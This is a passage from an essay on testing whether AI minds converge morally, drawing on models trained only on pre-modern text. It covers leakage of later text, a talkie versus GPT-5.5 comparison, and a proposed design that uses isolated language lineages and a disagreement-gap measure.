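They also tested several old-text models on 1,744 historical events. The chatbot version of talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of those after it. When they required only correct details, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. TypewriterLM scored about as low on events after its cutoff, but it also scored low on earlier ones. Its best version gave the right year and details for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff. A model that retains little of its training text will also retain little of any later text that leaked in, so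 a low score on later events doesn't prove that the training text contained nothing from after the cutoff.

Leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have got into TypewriterLM unnoticed, because finding them would require asking the right questions and having someone judge the answers. The concern is realistic, since the leak about the Civil Rights Act shows that some later material did get in.

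Liu's first attempt at a Chinese model shows how badly this can go wrong. Liu dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained hardly anything written between 1644 and 1840, but thousands of references to later reigns. Most of Liu's tests of the model's knowledge missed the later material, but it showed up when Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names up to 1840 and the model continued with the next one.

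Researchers could measure how much leaks of modern writing matter by adding some on purpose. They could train one model on old text alone and others on the same text with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of modern writing added, then compare the models' moral answers. If adding 0.1% made almost no difference, accidental leaks of about that size would be less worrying.

Liu ran a similar test with history, using a small model trained on text from before 1840. Relative to a modern model, later events were about 33% harder for it to predict than earlier ones. Adding later court records, which increased the training text by only 2.7%, cut this gap to 16%. A second run of the original model gave almost the same result, so the difference was unlikely to be an accident of training.

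All of these models are weak. On a common-sense test that involves predicting how a short passage continues, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough old text for a model as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be much better but still far from a superintelligence, and the supply of text from before 1931 is fixed.

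### What talkie and GPT-5.5 think is wrong

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, set out four conditions for experiments with old-text models. They had in mind experiments on people who talk to such a model, but the conditions apply equally well to a test of convergence:

- Historical grounding: researchers should say what text the model learned from. Old books mostly record the views of people who could write and get published, so talkie doesn't represent everyone alive in 1930.
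- Temporal integrity: the cutoff has to hold in the finished system, including its chatbot training and any filters, and asking the model about later events isn't enough to check this.
- Interaction specification: researchers should report how they chose the questions and prompts, because those choices can create the difference that they then report.
- Comparative attribution: if two models differ in size, style and training as well as in the age of their text, researchers can't attribute a difference in their answers to the text alone.

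Yakura and colleagues had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences with a moral verdict and a reason. The sentences covered subjects including contraception, the death penalty, spanking children, marriage between people of different races, same-sex relations, women in high political office, and wives who do paid work even though their husbands earn enough for the family. The two models' verdicts were opposite on ten of the twelve. In talkie's completions, the death penalty was justifiable for murder, and marriage between races was "unsuccessful" because racial differences would prevent harmony.

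Ten out of twelve overstates how much the models differ in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects. They took four of the sentences from a survey after ranking its questions by how much public opinion had changed. They also had to push GPT-5.5 to take a side, because in 94 of 300 trial answers it commented on the question instead. talkie's answers varied too, and it took both sides on euthanasia and spanking. When they compared talkie with the oldest available polls, its verdict matched the majority on only five of eight questions, so it isn't a reliable guide to what people thought.

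The disagreement shows that models can share an architecture and training method without agreeing about morality, but it can't settle whether GPT-5.5's verdicts reflect a moral discovery. A moral realist could attribute them to GPT-5.5's much greater capability, while a sceptic could attribute them to the modern text that it was trained on and talkie wasn't. talkie's modern twin could help separate these explanations, because it was trained on modern text but is about as weak as talkie. If the twin's answers matched GPT-5.5's on most questions, modern text alone would be enough to explain GPT-5.5's verdicts. Yakura and colleagues recommend using the twin in future studies, though they didn't use it in their own experiment.

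Their main result comes from 240 British and American adults, who each talked to one of the two models and tried to predict its verdicts. Before and after, the participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. So talking to talkie made participants think less well of people in the past, which isn't evidence for or against AI minds converging.

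### How a better test would work

A better test would start with at least three lineages that have little in common. Polish and English text make a poor pair, since both come from Christian Europe and educated Poles and English people read many of the same books. Chinese text from before 1840 is a better partner for English, but Liu's corpus includes Buddhist scriptures translated from Indian languages, so it would overlap with an Indian lineage. Each model's chatbot training would also have to come from its own lineage, perhaps by Luo and colleagues' method.

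Each lineage would need models at several levels of capability, with capability measured by something other than values. Old text is limited, so researchers would eventually have to improve the models another way, for example by training them on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark. These problems contain little moral instruction, and *Helpfulness Hurts* found that training on code disturbed models' values less than training them to be helpful did.

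The questions should be as neutral as possible. Yakura and colleagues had a useful rule that no sentence could contain moral vocabulary, so that the evaluation had to come from the model. They also found that models can misinterpret a plain sentence. The model talkie took "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" to be about childbirth until they added the word "deliberately". Researchers would therefore need to check how each model interprets a question, as Taves's team did with people. The twelve sentences Yakura and colleagues used all came from American surveys. A fairer set would take some questions from each lineage's own books, such as what a son owes a cruel father, and would also let the models raise subjects themselves.

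People who code the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them or what result the researchers expect. Kocur took some of these precautions when checking the largest Polish model for prejudice. Kocur read 32 passages that mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group, in random order and with the charged words unmarked, and judged 3 to be prejudiced. Five AI judges then scored about 300 such passages using the same written definition, and the highest rate of prejudice any judge reported was 6.3 times the lowest. With a spread that wide, a researcher could find agreement or disagreement by choosing a different AI judge. Using several human coders from different cultures and reporting how often they agree would be better.

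Researchers should also say in advance what each result would mean. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of how 14 models process moral language, is a good precedent. It discloses that some of its tests were designed after the main results were known, but even for those, it specified the measurements and the interpretation of each possible outcome before running the models.

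### Measuring whether lineages are getting closer

Counting how often two models agree can be misleading, because weak models answer erratically. Suppose that a newly trained model from lineage A answers yes to some moral question with probability *a*, and one from lineage B does so with probability *b*. Two models from different lineages then disagree with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). Two models from lineage A disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and likewise for B. If we subtract the average disagreement within a lineage from the disagreement between lineages, we get

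$$a(1-b)+b(1-a)-\frac{2a(1-a)+2b(1-b)}{2}=(a-b)^2$$

This gap is 0 when the lineages give the same mixture of answers and 1 when they always give opposite answers. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Chance of yes, A and B | Disagreement between lineages | Disagreement within a lineage | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak models, almost guessing | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
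| Strong models with different values | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.81 |
| Strong models with the same values | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0 |

The weak models in the first row have a tiny gap because they barely have views. Evidence for convergence would therefore need both a small gap and little disagreement within each lineage, across many questions. Measuring this requires several training runs per lineage. Kocur trained each Polish model only once, so he couldn't tell how much another run would differ. Liu's small models each took about four hours on a single chip, so ten runs for each of three lineages would take about five days. Models that small couldn't reason about ethics in any depth, but they would be good enough to test the method.

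### What each explanation predicts

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, proposed a test of this kind for human societies. Each society could be scored from −1 to +1 on values such as racial equality. If the morally correct score is +0.8 and societies tend to find it, those near +0.8 should stay there, and those at −0.6 should drift towards it over the centuries, with some setbacks. If values just wander, no score should be especially hard to leave, and trends should run in both directions.

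With AI, researchers could choose the starting points instead of relying on those found in history. They could train some models to start at −0.6 and others at +0.8, then make them all more capable. The following table extends the idea to the other things researchers can change.

| Change | If minds really converge | If shared framing explains their agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability rises in isolated lineages | The gap between lineages shrinks, and models within each lineage agree with each other | Each lineage becomes more consistent in its own views, and the gap stays or grows |
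| Lineages have less text in common | Most of the agreement survives | Agreement falls with the overlap |
| Wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Verdicts, reasons and exceptions stay much the same | Agreement weakens, or verdicts follow the wording |
| The conclusion opposes the starting text | Stronger models in several lineages reject the same parts of what they read | Models keep the views in their text, or depart from them in unrelated directions |

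When models have trained on the same texts, comparing them as capability rises does little to separate real convergence from shared framing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* mentions earlier work in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely, but that result could reflect either one. Shared framing would not explain growing agreement between isolated lineages of models trained on separate texts, because learning more from Chinese classics would not in itself make a model more like one trained on English newspapers.

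Wording can greatly change test results. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Period style could also change moral answers, so each lineage should get every question in its own style and in the others'.

Conclusions that oppose a model's training text would be the most informative. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that authors usually defend what their readers will find acceptable, so a model trained to predict their text also picks up those readers' morals. Kocur's models, for example, reproduced the antisemitism of Polish newspapers. If more capable versions rejected it, and stronger models in other lineages rejected the prejudices of their own training texts, it would be hard to explain this by shared framing.

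It wouldn't be impossible, though. Old books contain dissent, as well as general principles that conflict with their particular judgments. Some people who talked to talkie noticed that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups harshly. A more consistent model might drop the harsh judgments to fit the principle it already had. That would be convergence through idealisation, and it would happen in every lineage whose books praise equality. To look for discovery, researchers would have to remove both the dissent and the principle from the training text and check the result by hand.

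### Changing whether cooperation pays

Suppose three isolated lineages all came to value honesty as they became more capable. Moral truth could explain this, but so could the usefulness of honesty. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying whether honesty is useful. In the earlier example of repeated trades, an honest agent does better than a cheat when the chance of another trade is 90%, and worse when it is 20%. Researchers could train some copies from each lineage under the first condition and some under the second.

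If only the copies from the first world came to approve of honesty, the payoff from repeated trade would explain their agreement. If the copies from both worlds did, the payoff would be a less likely cause, but their books could still be one, since nearly every human tradition praises honesty. Ideally, the test would therefore use a value that the books oppose or never mention.

Researchers have to vary how useful a value is to the models while they are learning, because a value that began as a means can become a final value. If honesty was useful to every model during training, some might stay honest after it stopped being useful. An observer who saw only the later honesty could easily miss that it began as a means.

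A realist could reasonably object that rewarding a mind for cheating might corrupt it, so its dishonesty wouldn't show that there was no moral truth to find. To address this, researchers could record moral judgments separately from conduct. A model that cheated and still judged cheating wrong would fit the realist's account, though researchers would have to rule out that it was repeating what it had read. They could also ask about cases where holding a value can't benefit the mind, such as whether it is wrong to hurt an animal that nobody else knows about and that can never retaliate. Cooperation gives minds little reason to agree about that, so if they did, we would have to look for another cause.

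Even in the best version of this test, all the training text would come from humans, so agreement between a Chinese and an English model might only reflect human nature. A positive result would therefore support convergence among minds that start from human culture, which is much narrower than the claim that all sufficiently advanced minds converge. To test the broader claim, researchers would need minds that had never learned from human text, perhaps agents that grew up in simulated worlds. Such agents might have no language we could understand, in which case we would have to infer their values from their choices.

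### Would one good argument be enough?

Some people would say that counting how many minds agree misses the point, because a convincing moral argument would be just as good no matter how few accepted it.

I think this is right when people can check every step. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* suggests that an AI's argument may play no part in its verdict, but even then people could judge the argument on its merits. However, a moral argument needs premises as well as valid steps. Someone who thinks suffering is bad no matter who suffers can argue well against cruelty to animals, but a mind that doesn't accept this premise has no reason to accept the argument. We can't use logic to decide which of them is right about the premise, and what seems obvious to a mind may depend on what it has read.

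Researchers could test this by letting the lineages exchange arguments. They would rewrite the English models' best moral arguments in the style of the Chinese books and give them to the Chinese models, along with equally fluent arguments containing a deliberate mistake, such as a word that changes its meaning halfway through. People can agree that this is a mistake whatever their moral views. If the Chinese models accepted the sound arguments much more often than the faulty ones, and the difference grew with capability, the sound arguments would probably have some force outside the culture they came from.

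The exchange should come last, because once minds have read the same argument, their agreement on its conclusion is no longer independent evidence. If an argument persuaded only models from the lineage that produced it, researchers could search that lineage's books for a premise the other models lacked, add it to the training text of a few Chinese models, and test whether the argument then persuaded them.
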